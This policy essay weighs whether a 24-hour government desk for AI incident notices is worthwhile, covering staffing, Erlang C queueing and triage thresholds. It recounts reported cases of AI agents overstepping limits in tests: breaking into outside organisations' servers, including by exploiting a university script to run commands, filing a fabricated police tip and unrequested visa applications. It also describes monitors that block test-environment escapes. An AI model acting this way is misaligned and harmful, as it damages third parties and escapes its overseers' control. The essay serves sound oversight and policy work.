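An early warning could limit the harm from AI incidents that continue after the first breach. An agent with a working password for another company's server can copy files, look for more passwords and move on to the next system. Thieves who have stolen a model's weights can pass copies to other people. Other incidents are over almost as soon as they start. When a model submits a false form, for example, any further damage depends on what the recipient does with it.

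Ortega warns that a cyber attack on critical infrastructure could bring down an electricity grid within hours. Ortega did not think the AI systems in public use in early 2025 posed threats on this scale, but based the argument on how quickly their abilities were growing. The evidence is stronger now, because AI agents have since broken into real organisations.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four such intrusions by Claude models. Each test's instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected the models to the internet. In one case, the model stopped when it worked out that its target belonged to an unrelated cloud account. According to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler, this happened in only one of the incidents that Anthropic disclosed in July, so nobody should count on an agent to stop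 by itself.

Harm could also grow too fast for a telephone call to help. The agents' "sheer capability, speed, and scale" unsettled Charlie Eriksen, a security researcher quoted by Fortune (2026). In the chemical plant example, the water intake was closed 55 minutes after the supervisor's call. An agent can do a lot of damage in that time, and only an automatic control can stop it within seconds. Anthropic has built such a control, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. A program watches for attempts to escape a test environment, blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person.

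A desk could therefore help with incidents that get past the automatic controls and keep causing harm for hours or days. Such incidents exist, so the premise is true, but they are only some of what people call AI incidents.

### Whether anyone notices in time

At 23:27 on 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent Philadelphia's police a false tip about an unsolved murder. Anthropic was running an automated test in which the model made up example tasks on randomly chosen web pages and carried them out. The model's instructions forbade it to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but did not forbid submitting forms. One page described the murder and included a tip form.

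The model wrote that it recalled "seeing someone matching the description" near the street named on the page, but the page contained no description of a suspect. The model left the name and contact fields empty and submitted the form. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that Anthropic thinks the model was only producing example content and was not trying to mislead anyone.

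The tip did no apparent harm, because the website's records marked it as spam and nobody forwarded it to investigators. Anthropic discovered it on 28 September. The police learned of it only when Anthropic told them on 7 October, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). They then searched their records and found it. (Anthropic's own report gives the date of the notice as 8 October, the day the company met the police.)

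The case of the 20 visa applications was similar. *Anthropic AI Agent Filed Real Visa Forms on US Gov Site* (Cross, 2026) reports that after its practice websites failed to load, Anthropic's model sent the State Department one application in May and 19 more in August. Anthropic discovered the applications in late September and told the department on 8 October, according to *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026).

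The table compares these delays with those in two intrusions. All the dates are in 2026.

| Incident | When it happened | When the developer found it or traced it to its own model | When the affected organisation knew |
|---|---|---|---|
| False tip to Philadelphia police | 18 July | 28 September, 72 days later | 7 October |
| First visa application | May | Late September, four or five months later | 8 October |
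| Nineteen more applications | August | Late September, three weeks to two months later | 8 October |
| Intrusion by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | January | August, six to eight months later | By 9 September |
| OpenAI agents' intrusion into Hugging Face | July | About a week later | Before OpenAI traced it |

If Anthropic had called a desk as soon as it found the false tip, the police would have heard nine days earlier. Keeping the desk open at night would have mattered even less. If an engineer had found the tip at 03:00 and waited for an office to open at 09:00, the wait would have added six hours to a delay of more than ten weeks.

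Earlier detection would have achieved more in the visa case. If Anthropic had noticed the May application within a few days, it could have corrected the test and probably prevented the other 19 without needing a government desk.

These incidents are hard to find because the evidence is scattered among a very large number of transcripts, the records of what a model did. Anthropic found three of the four intrusions by scanning about 141,000 transcripts. It missed the fourth, from January, because it had overlooked a set of transcripts from tests with internet access. Staff came across the set in August while gathering material for METR, an independent evaluator. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first pass selected 9.2 million for Claude to review, and the review found no further cases of similar or greater severity.

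Victims sometimes notice an incident first. Hugging Face had contacted the FBI by the time OpenAI traced the intrusion to its own testing, according to Lowenstein Sandler. But a victim is more likely to notice a break-in on its servers than one false form among many genuine ones.

The counterargument is that detection is improving. Anthropic's new control alerts a person while a test is still running, and the company says its tools blocked every case in its October report when it tested them on those cases. It has also turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring works. Success on known cases is weak evidence about new ones, but live alerts would strengthen the case for a round-the-clock desk, because a developer alerted at 03:00 would have a reason to call at 03:00. Most of the incidents disclosed so far, though, were not detected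 promptly, and better monitoring would have done more good than a faster way to report.

### What an outsider could add

A developer can usually stop its own agent without help by ending the run and cancelling the passwords the agent was using, but the developer cannot clean up someone else's system. Only the police could remove the false tip from their records, and only the State Department could discard the visa applications.

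That does not yet require a desk, because a developer that knows whom its agent has affected can call them directly. Anthropic itself contacted the Philadelphia police and the State Department, and passing the messages through a watch officer would have added a step. The argument for a relay is stronger if an agent has reached hundreds of organisations, or if the developer has only a list of IP addresses and does not know who owns them.

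A desk could be even more useful when the victim calls first. In the week before OpenAI traced the Hugging Face intrusion to its own tests, a watch officer could have called each of the major developers, given them the times and addresses involved, and asked whether any of their agents was responsible. This might have saved several days if each developer had someone who could answer the phone and search its records quickly. No single company can do this as well, because a victim may not know whom to ask, and a developer may not want to tell its competitors about a suspected accident.

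Ortega and the Frontier Model Forum disagree about urgent notices partly because they expect different things from them. Ortega sees a notice as the first step towards containing an incident. The Forum describes incident reporting as happening after an incident, to keep regulators informed and support their oversight. It treats the response as separate work, led mainly by the developer's technical, legal and security staff, with government agencies joining in serious cases. Its advice to allow time for thorough analysis therefore suits a report to a regulator, but not a call about an agent that is still inside a hospital's network.

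The Philadelphia case shows how easily a company can mix up the two. Anthropic said it had told the police as soon as its technical review was complete. But the police didn't need the review to deal with the tip. Anthropic could have told them on 28 September that one of its models had probably sent a false tip on 18 July, given the exact time it was sent, and asked them to disregard the tip.

The Forum also advises institutions to base their response capacity on the number and severity of the incidents they expect. Ortega's agency would need response capacity too, because its job would include coordinating containment.

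### Whether those who know will call

A nuclear plant has strong reasons to call. It needs a licence to operate, the Commission has an inspector on site who may notice what happened, and the plant can retract an unnecessary notice with little embarrassment. An AI developer has no such licence and no resident inspector, and federal law does not clearly require it to call. If Anthropic had said nothing about the false tip, the tip would probably have stayed in the spam records.

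Reporting an incident can also be expensive, because a notice records when the company knew about it, which may help somebody sue. After Anthropic disclosed the October cases, the police called the delay "unacceptable", and the White House task force described the incidents as "unauthorized and fraudulent use" of government and other systems. The task force told Anthropic to provide remediation to the organisations affected and to any Americans harmed. Curi and colleagues report that it also called notice "not optional".

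But much of this criticism was about the delay, so an earlier call would have spared the company some of it. A company has a strong reason to report early if it expects others to find out, but it may still prefer to say nothing if it expects nobody to. Threatening to punish late reports could make such a company even less willing to report once it is already late.

According to Bot Mutiny, Conrad Stosz, a former head of the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, told TechCrunch it was encouraging that Anthropic had come forward voluntarily. But he said the October disclosures showed the need for credible outside verification. An auditor who could search a developer's records would make it riskier for the developer to stay silent, much as inspectors do at nuclear plants.

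Developers also have legitimate reasons for secrecy. A notice might reveal what an unreleased model can do, or expose a weakness in the victim's systems. In one of the October cases, a Claude model could not reach a tool hosted by a university. The model found a script on the university's server that returned any requested file, and used it to copy the script's own code, which had a flaw that let the model run commands on the server. Anyone with a full account of this could try the same attack.

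Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) leaves out the names of the organisations affected, partly at their request. An AI desk could not safely copy the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's practice of publishing most notices by the next working day. But it could keep the first call short. A responder needs to know which system the agent reached, when, and whether the agent is still active, and can usually start work without knowing how the model was trained.

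The Frontier Model Forum warns that companies share less if they fear penalties, lawsuits or helping their competitors, but its warning concerns voluntary exchanges. It is a weaker argument against a duty to call about ongoing harm, because the victim needs a warning whether or not the developer is willing to give one.

Someone inside the company must also have the authority to call. At a nuclear plant this is usually the shift manager. At an AI developer, the engineer who sees the alarm may have to wake a manager, who may want to consult a lawyer. In a follow-up letter he published, Greg Casar, a member of Congress from Texas, has asked Anthropic for its internal rules on when staff must tell the company's leaders, affected parties and the government about an incident. The question is useful because a 24-hour deadline leaves little time to decide who is allowed to call.

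An employee may also be worried when the company is not. In *Why we need an AI safety hotline* (2024), the law professor Kevin Frazier proposed a line for people at AI companies who have concerns about a model before its release. These callers need confidential advice from someone who understands the technology. They may have no accident to report and no victim to warn, so a watch officer trained to alert responders would be the wrong person to answer. A government could set up both lines, but Frazier's argument for an advice line does not also justify a round-the-clock incident line.

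### How far the comparison with older industries holds

The analogy is strongest in the first hours, when the company knows more than anyone outside it but its knowledge is still incomplete. Enbridge had oil in a creek but waited for confirmation before it called, and Anthropic had a false tip in its records but waited for a technical review. In both cases, a short early notice that admitted uncertainty would have been more useful to others than a later, more complete one.

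The analogy does not hold for location, because an AI agent may run in one country, under the control of a company in another, and break into a server in a third. A watch officer would have to choose the responder based on who owns the affected system and what kind of harm it faces, rather than from a map, as for a spill.

AI also has no agreed alarm readings like those in a nuclear plant's emergency plan. Ortega tries to supply something similar. Before releasing a model, the developer would write a "national security case", a structured argument that the model does not pose an unacceptable threat. One of its claims might be that the model cannot help a technically skilled person who is not a security expert to find and exploit software flaws. Any event that weakened a claim would count as an incident.

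This has an advantage, because the developer does some of the thinking before an accident. But the threshold is a poor fit for an urgent desk. Suppose a researcher publishes a test showing that the model is better at finding software flaws than its developer believed. That weakens a claim, so the developer would have to report it within 24 hours, even though nobody has attacked anything. The false tip to the police would probably not count, because it is unrelated to any claim about cyber attacks or pathogens. Ortega's scheme also concentrates on publicly released systems, so it would probably exclude the early version of Opus 4.6 that broke into a company's systems in January.

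The Forum warns that broad definitions could produce so many reports that officials miss the serious ones, and that vague definitions would lead companies to report different things. Ortega's definition is open to both objections, because almost any new finding about a model might weaken some claim. If urgent calls were limited to cases such as an agent that still has access to someone else's system, new research findings would go in a written report.

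The centre would have few regular callers. The Forum's information-sharing agreement started with six companies: Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. A watch officer could know the night contact at each company by name and rehearse with them every month. But with so few callers, none could stay anonymous, and if one company didn't report, the centre could be missing a lot of information. Watch officers would also get much less practice than those at the National Response Center.

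The harm can occur in many unrelated places. The organisations in Anthropic's October report included a city police force, a federal department, a university, a local government and a state agency. The National Response Center is a better model for reporting such harm than a nuclear plant's direct line to one specialist regulator.

### Rare events and a cheaper alternative

Whether a desk is worth its cost depends on how often serious incidents happen, how often a call would make a difference, and how much harm it would prevent. Suppose, for illustration, that a desk costs $5 million a year and that a serious incident happens once every ten years. Suppose also that somebody notices in time in half of incidents, that they call in half of those cases, and that an outsider can help in half of the cases where they call. The desk would then make a difference in one incident out of eight, or once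 every 80 years, and would have to prevent $400 million of harm each time to pay for itself.

Accidents can be that expensive. Enbridge's clean-up at Marshall cost more than $767 million. But the $400 million figure depends heavily on the assumptions. If serious incidents happened every year, the desk would have to prevent only $40 million of harm each time it made a difference. If they stayed rare but better monitoring raised the chance of noticing them from 50% to 90%, the figure would be about $222 million. Nobody has a reliable estimate of how often AI incidents become serious, and counting every escape from a test environment would overstate the rate.

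Some other reforms would not need night staff. GovAI found gaps in California's reporting threshold and in European investigations. A round-the-clock desk would not close them, but governments could do so by changing their rules.

The main alternative to a new desk is a web form with an officer on call. The developer would enter the time, the systems affected and a callback number, and say whether the agent was still active. If it was, the form would page the officer at home. The officer would have to reply within 15 minutes, or the system would page someone else. All other reports would wait until the morning.

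A delay of a quarter of an hour would be too long for a suspicious aircraft near Washington, but it would have made no difference for most of the AI incidents disclosed so far, because the delays in those cases lasted days or months. A staffed desk does not guarantee an immediate answer either. Enbridge needed 24 minutes and two calls to report its spill to the National Response Center.

A form also has weaknesses. No one is there to ask a frightened engineer what an unclear answer means, and an agent that has got into the developer's network might be able to read or block the message. The officer could be out of range or already dealing with another incident. The form should therefore show a telephone number that works without the company's own systems, and an urgent notice should count as delivered only when a person has confirmed receiving it.

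A government could also send urgent AI calls to a desk that is already staffed around the clock, such as CISA's operations center, and keep an AI specialist on call to help. The Frontier Model Forum recommends the general approach of building on the staff and procedures that institutions already have for other incidents. Callers could reach a person at any hour, and the government would not need a separate night shift for a handful of companies. The watch officers would need training for incidents that involve no hacking. On present evidence, this is a better first step than a new centre, and the government could use the number of night calls to judge whether AI needs its own desk.

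## Staffing a desk that never closes

Staffing one seat around the clock all year takes five people. A year has 8,760 hours, and a full-time employee works about 1,760 of them after weekends, holidays and leave (8,760 ÷ 1,760 = 4.98). An office open 40 hours a week needs 1.2 people per seat, so opening at night and at weekends roughly quadruples the staff needed.

Staffing a seat around the clock with five people leaves little time for training and nobody to supervise. In its 2017 budget, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission counted only 1,420 productive hours per person, to allow for illness, leave and professional development, according to its inspector general's *Evaluation of NRC's Headquarters Operations Center Staffing* (2018). At that rate, each seat takes 6.2 people. The National Response Center used a similar figure when another agency wanted its own hotline, charging for five operators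 and a supervisor, according to the National Response Team.

### How many seats a desk needs

The number of officers needed on duty depends on how many calls come in and how long each one takes. The National Response Center handles about 30,000 reports a year, or 3.4 an hour. Suppose each report is one call and takes 15 minutes. That makes 51 minutes of work an hour, which one officer could manage if the calls came at even intervals. But if they come at random, 86% of callers would find the officer busy, and those callers would wait an hour and three-quarters on average.

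Erlang C, a formula named after the Danish telephone engineer Agner Erlang, gives the share of callers who have to wait. The workload, *a*, is the number of calls per hour multiplied by the hours each one takes, so here *a* = 3.42 × 0.25 = 0.856. With *n* seats, where *n* is greater than *a*:

P(wait) = B ÷ (S + B)

S = 1 + a + a²/2! + … + aⁿ⁻¹/(n − 1)!

B = (aⁿ/n!) × n/(n − a)

S covers the situations in which at least one officer is free, and B covers those in which all are busy. With two seats, S is 1.856 and B is 0.641, so the share who wait is 0.641 ÷ (1.856 + 0.641), or 26%. With three seats, S is 2.223 and B is 0.146, and the share falls to 6%.

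| Seats | People, at five per seat | Callers who wait, at 15 minutes a call | Average wait for those who wait | Callers who wait, at 30 minutes a call |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 86% | 1 h 44 min | The queue keeps growing |
| 2 | 10 | 26% | 13 min | 79% |
| 3 | 15 | 6% | 7 min | 32% |
| 4 | 20 | 1% | 5 min | 11% |

The centre's actual staffing is close to the third row. The U.S. Coast Guard advertised for a supervisor of 15 call-centre posts (*Environmental Response Supervisory Program Specialist (Watch Team)*, closed May 2026). That would be enough to staff three seats around the clock, though the centre may put more people on duty during the day than at night.

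The last column matters because 15 minutes is only an assumption, and an officer has to take the call and send about seven notices for each report. It also describes a busy afternoon when 15-minute calls arrive at twice the usual rate, because doubling the number of calls has the same effect on the share of callers who wait as doubling their length.

Erlang C assumes that calls arrive independently at a steady average rate, that their lengths follow an exponential distribution (many short calls and a few long ones), that any free officer can take any call, and that callers never hang up. In practice, some callers do hang up, as Enbridge's first caller did after six minutes, and one large spill can prompt many calls at once. Waits at the busiest times will probably be longer than the averages in the table.

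### An AI desk with 200 calls a year

Nobody knows how many urgent notices an AI desk would receive. At 200 a year, one would arrive every 44 hours on average. If each took 15 minutes, a desk with one officer on duty would be busy for 50 hours a year and idle for the other 99.4% of the time. Each notice might take longer, because the officer could have to find out who owns a server before warning anyone, so the table also shows the result for two hours each.

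| Notices a year | Average gap | Time busy, at 15 minutes each | Time busy, at 2 hours each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 18 days | 0.06% | 0.5% |
| 200 | 44 hours | 0.6% | 4.6% |
| 2,000 | 4.4 hours | 6% | 46% |

With one seat, the share of callers who have to wait equals the share of time the officer is busy. At 200 notices a year, about one caller a year would wait if calls took 15 minutes, and about nine would if calls took two hours. Volume alone would justify a second seat only in the bottom right-hand case, where it would cut the share who wait from 46% to 8%.

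An existing desk could easily take AI incident calls as well. If a three-seat desk as busy as the National Response Center also took 200 two-hour AI calls a year, the share of all callers who had to wait would rise from about 6% to about 7%.

### Rosters, qualifications and pay

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps two people on duty at its Operations Center. One takes calls and decides what to do, while the other helps with procedures and communications. They work 12-hour shifts, seven days in every fourteen. The inspector general describes a 60-week rota: 36 weeks in the lead role, 18 in the supporting role and 6 in the office. Officers use the office weeks for training and leave, or to cover for colleagues. Because the rota is longer than a year, people don't have to work the same holidays every year.

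Staffing two seats around the clock takes 17,520 hours a year. Nine people on this rota could just cover those hours if nobody fell ill, took leave during a shift week or went on a course. If each person works 1,420 productive hours a year, the desk needs 12.3 posts. The Commission had 12.5 posts until it cut the number to 11 for the 2017 fiscal year, expecting regional staff to cover any shortage.

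Retirements and promotions then reduced the number of officers by a quarter from its 2016 level, and hiring freezes delayed replacements. For 12 weeks only nine officers were left, and at one point only seven could work because of leave and illness. Each officer worked between 40 and 172 hours of overtime. Regional staff covered 73 shifts, mostly at short notice. On 14 shifts, the second person on duty was not qualified for either role. Officers received more than 670 hours of training in the first half of the year but only 28 in the second.

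The center kept working, though no event during those 14 shifts fully tested it. The inspector general thought fatigue might explain some of the officers' errors that year, but could not establish that errors had increased. Managers had underestimated the effect of the cut partly because they did not understand the rota. The watch officers were the agency's only shift workers and had largely managed themselves.

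The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has since trained a pool of backup officers, according to the NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Status of Recommendations* (2019). It also decided to take further action on staffing if the whole team's projected overtime reaches 700 hours a year. That threshold is about 40% of one person's working year, low enough that managers should notice a shortage before it becomes severe. In 2026 a reorganisation moved the Commission's incident response programmes into its reactor regulation office, whose managers may again have little experience of shift work.

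Nuclear watch officers are well paid. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Nuclear Systems Engineer/Scientist (HOO/HERO) Job in Rockville, MD* (2025) offered a salary of $120,579 to $185,234. Applicants needed a background in engineering or physical science and detailed knowledge of reactors. New officers must qualify for both roles on the shift.

The National Response Center pays its watch officers much less. The U.S. Coast Guard's *Program Specialist (Environmental Response Team)*, advertised in July 2026, offered $71,000 to $92,000 for a job passing on about 31,000 incident reports a year. Under an older Coast Guard advertisement for similar work, recruits needed no degree but had to be certified as duty officers within 12 months. Supervisors check the quality of calls and reports and help answer the telephone.

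The NTSB's Response Operations Center is part of a small division that also manages the agency's drones, evidence and official passports. According to the NTSB's *Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request* (2026), the agency takes on over 1,300 new domestic cases and about 450 foreign ones a year, which together average one every five hours. It had 416 employees in September 2025, after a hiring freeze and a series of departures, and asked for $145 million to employ the equivalent of 445 full-time staff.

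### A script or a specialist

A generalist with a script asks every caller the same questions and can learn the job without years of technical experience. This suits a relay such as the National Response Center. But some of the agencies surveyed in 2005 wanted the center's operators to have better technical knowledge so they could write better reports.

A specialist can question the caller's answers. Suppose an engineer at an AI developer reports that the company has cancelled the password its agent was using. A generalist would write this down and move on, but a specialist would ask whether the agent had created other accounts or started a copy of itself on another company's server, in which case cancelling one password would not have stopped it.

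The specialist's knowledge need not come from a degree. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Continuity Watch Officer* advertised a related post in August 2026 that had no education requirement but called for at least a year's experience in work such as assessing event reports and running exercises. The FAA recruits air traffic control specialists as round-the-clock watch officers for aviation incidents. These people already know the vocabulary and can recognise an answer that makes no sense. An AI desk could recruit people who have responded to attacks on computer networks and train them on AI agents.

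The NTSB combines both approaches. Its watch officers work around the clock, while senior investigators take turns as the on-call duty officer and receive notices from airlines, according to FederalGovernmentJobs.us' *Senior Aviation Accident Investigator (IIC) Job in Washington, DC*. On an AI desk, the generalist would take the first details, call any responder who was obviously needed and bring a specialist into the conversation.

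At 200 notices a year, spread evenly over the week, the on-call specialist would receive about four calls a week. Three would come outside office hours, including one between midnight and 6 a.m. With eight specialists on the rota, each would be on call for six or seven weeks a year. The desk would also need a second specialist on call. If each answered 90% of calls within 15 minutes, independently of the other, calling the second whenever the first failed to answer would raise the share of calls answered to 99%.

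Specialists could also work some shifts to stay familiar with the desk. One regional post at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, in an advertisement that closed in September 2026, required the employee to spend at least 10% of their time on the watch. At 1,760 working hours a year, that is about fifteen 12-hour shifts. It would take 50 such specialists to fill one seat around the clock, so this arrangement works better as practice and backup than as the main source of staff.

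### Long quiet periods and sudden surges

Officers on a quiet desk forget how to do the job. If six officers shared 200 notices a year, each would take about 33, compared with roughly 2,000 for each of the 15 posts at the National Response Center. If one notice in twenty were serious, an officer would handle a serious one about every seven months.

Drills can make up for some of the missing practice. In the 2004 fiscal year, they accounted for nearly 900, or 3%, of the oil and chemical reports that the National Response Center received. That is more than four times the number of real notices assumed here for an AI desk. A weekly practice call from a developer, preferably at an awkward hour, would give officers experience and show whether the telephone numbers still worked.

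A quiet desk can also become overloaded within minutes. Suppose an agent breaks into many companies and 30 of them call almost at once. If one officer spends 15 minutes on each call, the last company waits 7 hours and 15 minutes. If the officer spends only three minutes on each first call, enough to take the essential details and a callback number, the last company waits 87 minutes. If four colleagues from a backup pool help, the longest wait falls to 15 minutes. The desk therefore needs a surge procedure and a list of people to bring in, but not five people on duty every night.

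AI tools could help in a surge by transcribing and translating calls and flagging when several callers describe the same intruder. They could also save time on a busy desk. If they cut calls at the National Response Center from 15 minutes to 10, the share of callers who waited would fall from 26% to 13% with two seats. A desk with 200 calls a year would seldom have a queue, so shorter calls would rarely reduce waiting there.

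These tools also have risks. If software transcribes one digit of a server's address wrongly, the officer may warn the wrong company, so the officer should read addresses back to the caller. If a desk uses a developer's model to record reports about that developer, it might disclose confidential information to the developer, and it could lose the tool during an incident involving the same model. Officers should practise working without such tools, and the desk should run them on systems it controls.

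### Clearances and independence

Security rules can make a staff shortage worse, as they did at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. In 2017, some of its new officers had the clearance their work required but not the higher clearance required for the room, which contained equipment for secret communications. They could work there only alongside someone with the higher clearance, so two of them could not staff a shift together even after qualifying.

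Staff on an AI desk will sometimes need to discuss classified information, for example if a foreign government steals a model, but a call about a false police tip involves none. The government could put the secure telephone in a separate room and require the higher clearance only for the people who use it, which would make it easier to hire staff and bring in backups.

Financial independence is harder to arrange. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission restricts the shares that some of its watch officers may own, and the FAA limits investments in aviation companies by the Aviation Safety Operations Officers at its regional operations centres. Those officers respond to urgent events before they tell their managers, so a financial interest could affect a decision that nobody else has checked.

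Many of the people who understand advanced AI models best have worked for the companies that build them, and may still own shares in them. Banning all of them would leave few specialists. The desk could instead require them to declare and sell their holdings, and keep them away from calls about a former employer for a fixed period. With two specialists from different backgrounds on call, one could take the calls the other had to avoid. A generalist on shift with no industry ties would also have a record of what the caller first reported.

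### Four possible hosts

| Host | Night cover | Knowledge of AI | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| New centre | About 12 new posts for two seats | It could recruit specialists | Too few calls to keep officers in practice |
| CISA's operations center | Already in place | It would need specialists on call | The agency has lost many staff |
| California State Warning Center | Already in place | It would need specialists on call | It serves one state |
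| AI institute | On-call rota only | Probably the strongest | Specialists would have to answer at night |

A new centre would probably need two officers on duty at all times, even with few calls, because one officer cannot keep a caller on the line and telephone a responder at the same time. At the middle of the nuclear pay range, 12.3 posts would cost about $1.9 million a year in salaries, or about $9,400 per notice at 200 notices a year. The 15 posts at the National Response Center, at the middle of their own pay range, cost about $39 in salaries per report. Neither figure includes supervisors, benefits or premises. The government could justify $9,400 for a call that stopped a serious attack, but most calls would not stop one.

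CISA's operations center already has night staff who understand hacked networks, but the agency lost nearly 1,000 employees, about a third of its workforce, in the first half of 2025. ITPro's *US lawmakers say CISA cuts raise 'serious concerns'* reported that loss, along with a planned budget cut of about $700 million that would remove around 900 jobs. The agency was still trying to rebuild in June 2026, according to *One Year After DOGE Cuts, Cybersecurity Agency Struggles Over Staffing* (Bhakta, 2026).

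Axios' *Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack* (2026) reported in May that CISA lacked "the bench strength" to advise policymakers on how cyber threats were changing, and that Trump had yet to nominate a permanent director. Some experts had doubted the agency's ability to protect critical infrastructure even before the cuts. These accounts concern the whole agency, but its operations floor may be in better shape. Before sending calls about AI incidents there, the government should check how many qualified officers work each night shift and how much overtime they do.

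CISA also depends on annual funding for its parent department. In February 2026, it expected to send most of its workforce home if that funding lapsed, which would have impaired its response to cyber attacks, according to Defense One's *CISA to furlough most of its workforce under impending DHS shutdown* (2026). An operations center could stay open during a shutdown, but its staff might have few people elsewhere in the agency to call for help.

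California's State Warning Center takes urgent calls about other hazards, so its officers get regular practice. On-call specialists could come from the California Cybersecurity Integration Center, which is responsible for the AI reporting page at Cal OES, if enough of its staff were willing and suitably experienced. Several large developers are based in the state, but a California officer would often have to pass a call to federal agencies or another state, and developers might have to repeat the call elsewhere.

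An AI institute, such as the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, could provide specialists who know how agents behave. But if it used only an on-call rota, callers might wait 15 minutes or more for a person to answer. Before accepting the job, the institute would have to find out how many of its staff could join the rota, since with only three people, each would be on call for more than 17 weeks a year.

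Two hosts together would work better than any single one. An AI institute could own the telephone number, write the questions, provide the specialists, and pay an agency that already has a night shift to answer the calls. The National Response Center did something similar in 2005, when it ran a 24-hour emergency line for the federal railway regulator. Agencies with such a line paid for its staff, plus $6,000 a year for the telephone connection.

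CISA is the natural agency to answer an AI line if its night shift is adequately staffed. Because the institute would own the number, it could redirect calls to another desk if CISA lost more staff or had to close its operations floor. In 2005, the National Response Center had two reserve sites, one nearby in Virginia for short interruptions and one in West Virginia for longer ones. An AI desk would also need a reserve site, on a separate network in case an AI agent disabled the first one.

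## Triage: sorting first reports when little is known

Triage means deciding how urgent a notice is and who must know about it. Suppose an engineer calls at 02:00 to say that an AI agent has sent data to an unknown server. The watch officer has to decide whether to wake anyone and, if so, whom: the server's owner, the police or an AI specialist.

The officer can err by raising a false alert, which wakes people needlessly and makes them slower to believe the next alert, or by missing an emergency, which lets the harm grow. The dispatchers at Marshall missed an emergency when they told caller after caller that firefighters had already looked into the smell. The FAA raised a false alert on 11 September 2001, when it reported that an aircraft that had already crashed was heading for Washington. An officer who alerts more readily will miss fewer emergencies but raise more false alerts, and only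 better information reduces both kinds of error.

### When to alert

A simple rule balances the two errors. Let *p* be the probability that the notice concerns a real emergency. An alert costs *C*, because the responders start work whether or not the emergency is real. If it is real, an early alert averts a loss of *L*. The expected gain from alerting is *pL* − *C*, so the officer should alert when

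p > C ÷ L

If a false alert costs $20,000 and an early alert would avert $10 million of harm, the officer should alert whenever the chance of a real incident is above 0.2%, or one in 500. An officer who is 99% sure that nothing is wrong should therefore still alert.

*L* covers only the harm an early alert would prevent, which may be much less than the total harm. If an alert tonight would save $100,000 more than one in the morning, the threshold rises to 20%.

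*C* depends on what the alert asks people to do. Checking a company's logs might take $500 of an engineer's time, which puts the threshold at 0.005%. Disconnecting a hospital's network might cost $1 million, which puts it at 10%. An officer can therefore ask for log checks immediately and wait for confirmation before asking a hospital to disconnect.

Sometimes the officer can check first. Suppose the $10 million of harm builds up evenly over ten hours, and a ten-minute call would settle whether the emergency is real. If it is real, the delay costs about $167,000. Checking first is then the better choice when *p* is below 20,000 ÷ (20,000 + 167,000), or about 11%. Above that, the officer should alert at once and check afterwards.

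The people who design the desk should do these calculations in advance and turn the results into a few fixed instructions, because the inputs are guesses and staff on a night shift will not do the calculations themselves.

### Why most alerts will be false

Even a good sorter raises mostly false alerts if real emergencies are rare. Suppose a desk receives 1,000 notices, of which 10 concern real emergencies. If its sorter catches 95% of the real ones and wrongly flags 10% of the rest, it will raise 99 false alerts and only 9 or 10 real ones.

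| | Real emergencies | Other notices | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 9.5 | 99 | 108.5 |
| No alert | 0.5 | 891 | 891.5 |
| Total | 10 | 990 | 1,000 |

The desk raises about 109 alerts, and fewer than 10 of them are real, so a responder who receives one has a 91% chance of finding nothing wrong.

Flagged notices still warrant an alert under the rule, because about 8.8% of them are real, far above the 0.2% threshold. The alerts cost $2.2 million and avert $95 million of harm. Only 0.06% of unflagged notices are real, so the desk is right to leave them until morning. If real emergencies were rarer than about one in 4,700 notices, even a flagged notice would fall below the threshold.

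Serious cases seem to be a small share of AI incidents. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) rated 96% of the autonomous-vehicle incidents it studied as negligible or minor. Urgent notices from AI developers may include a higher share of serious ones, because a company has little reason to call about minor incidents. If a desk received 200 notices a year and one in twenty was serious, the same sorter would raise about 29 alerts, and a third of them would be real. That share would probably be lower for a line open to the public.

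### Alert fatigue

The $20,000 figure leaves out how a false alert affects later responses. Suppose that after 99 false alerts, responders act promptly on only 60% of the real ones. The desk then averts $57 million of harm instead of $95 million. The $38 million difference is about $384,000 per false alert, many times the cost of the call-out.

With that added to *C*, and with each real alert now averting only $6 million in harm on average, the threshold rises from 0.2% to 6.7%. The flagged notices still pass, but narrowly, since 8.8% of them are real. A sorter that wrongly flagged 15% of ordinary notices instead of 10% would lower that share to 6%. If fatigue cost as much per false alert as before, many of those alerts would do more harm than good.

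Making most alerts less disruptive is better than raising the threshold for all of them, because a higher threshold means more missed emergencies. The officer can telephone about the most serious notices, send a message about others and collect the rest in a morning list. Responders should also hear what came of each alert, because people who never learn that an alert was useful will soon assume that none are.

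A computer can read large numbers of false alarms without tiring. In Anthropic's search for further intrusions, Claude checked millions of transcripts, more than any team of people could have reviewed. But a person still has to respond to the few alerts that get through, and has to trust them.

### Sorting by the caller or by the desk

The caller can do much of the sorting if the rules fix categories in advance. Staff at a nuclear plant match an event to a list that gives the deadline for reporting it. Ortega proposes that AI developers draw up their own lists before an incident. This approach uses the knowledge of the people closest to the event and leaves a tired engineer with less to decide. It fails when the list omits an event or the caller can't tell whether the event fits a category.

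Both failures are likely under current AI laws. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) sets out eight criteria for deciding which AI incidents need an international response and applies them to ten cases. Five cases called for escalation, two for an alert, and three for neither. The researchers also found that the EU's AI Act and California's SB 53 are mostly triggered by confirmed harm. When someone steals a model's weights, for example, the developer can detect the theft, but the harm happens later on computers it can't observe, and the people who could see the harm don't know about the theft.

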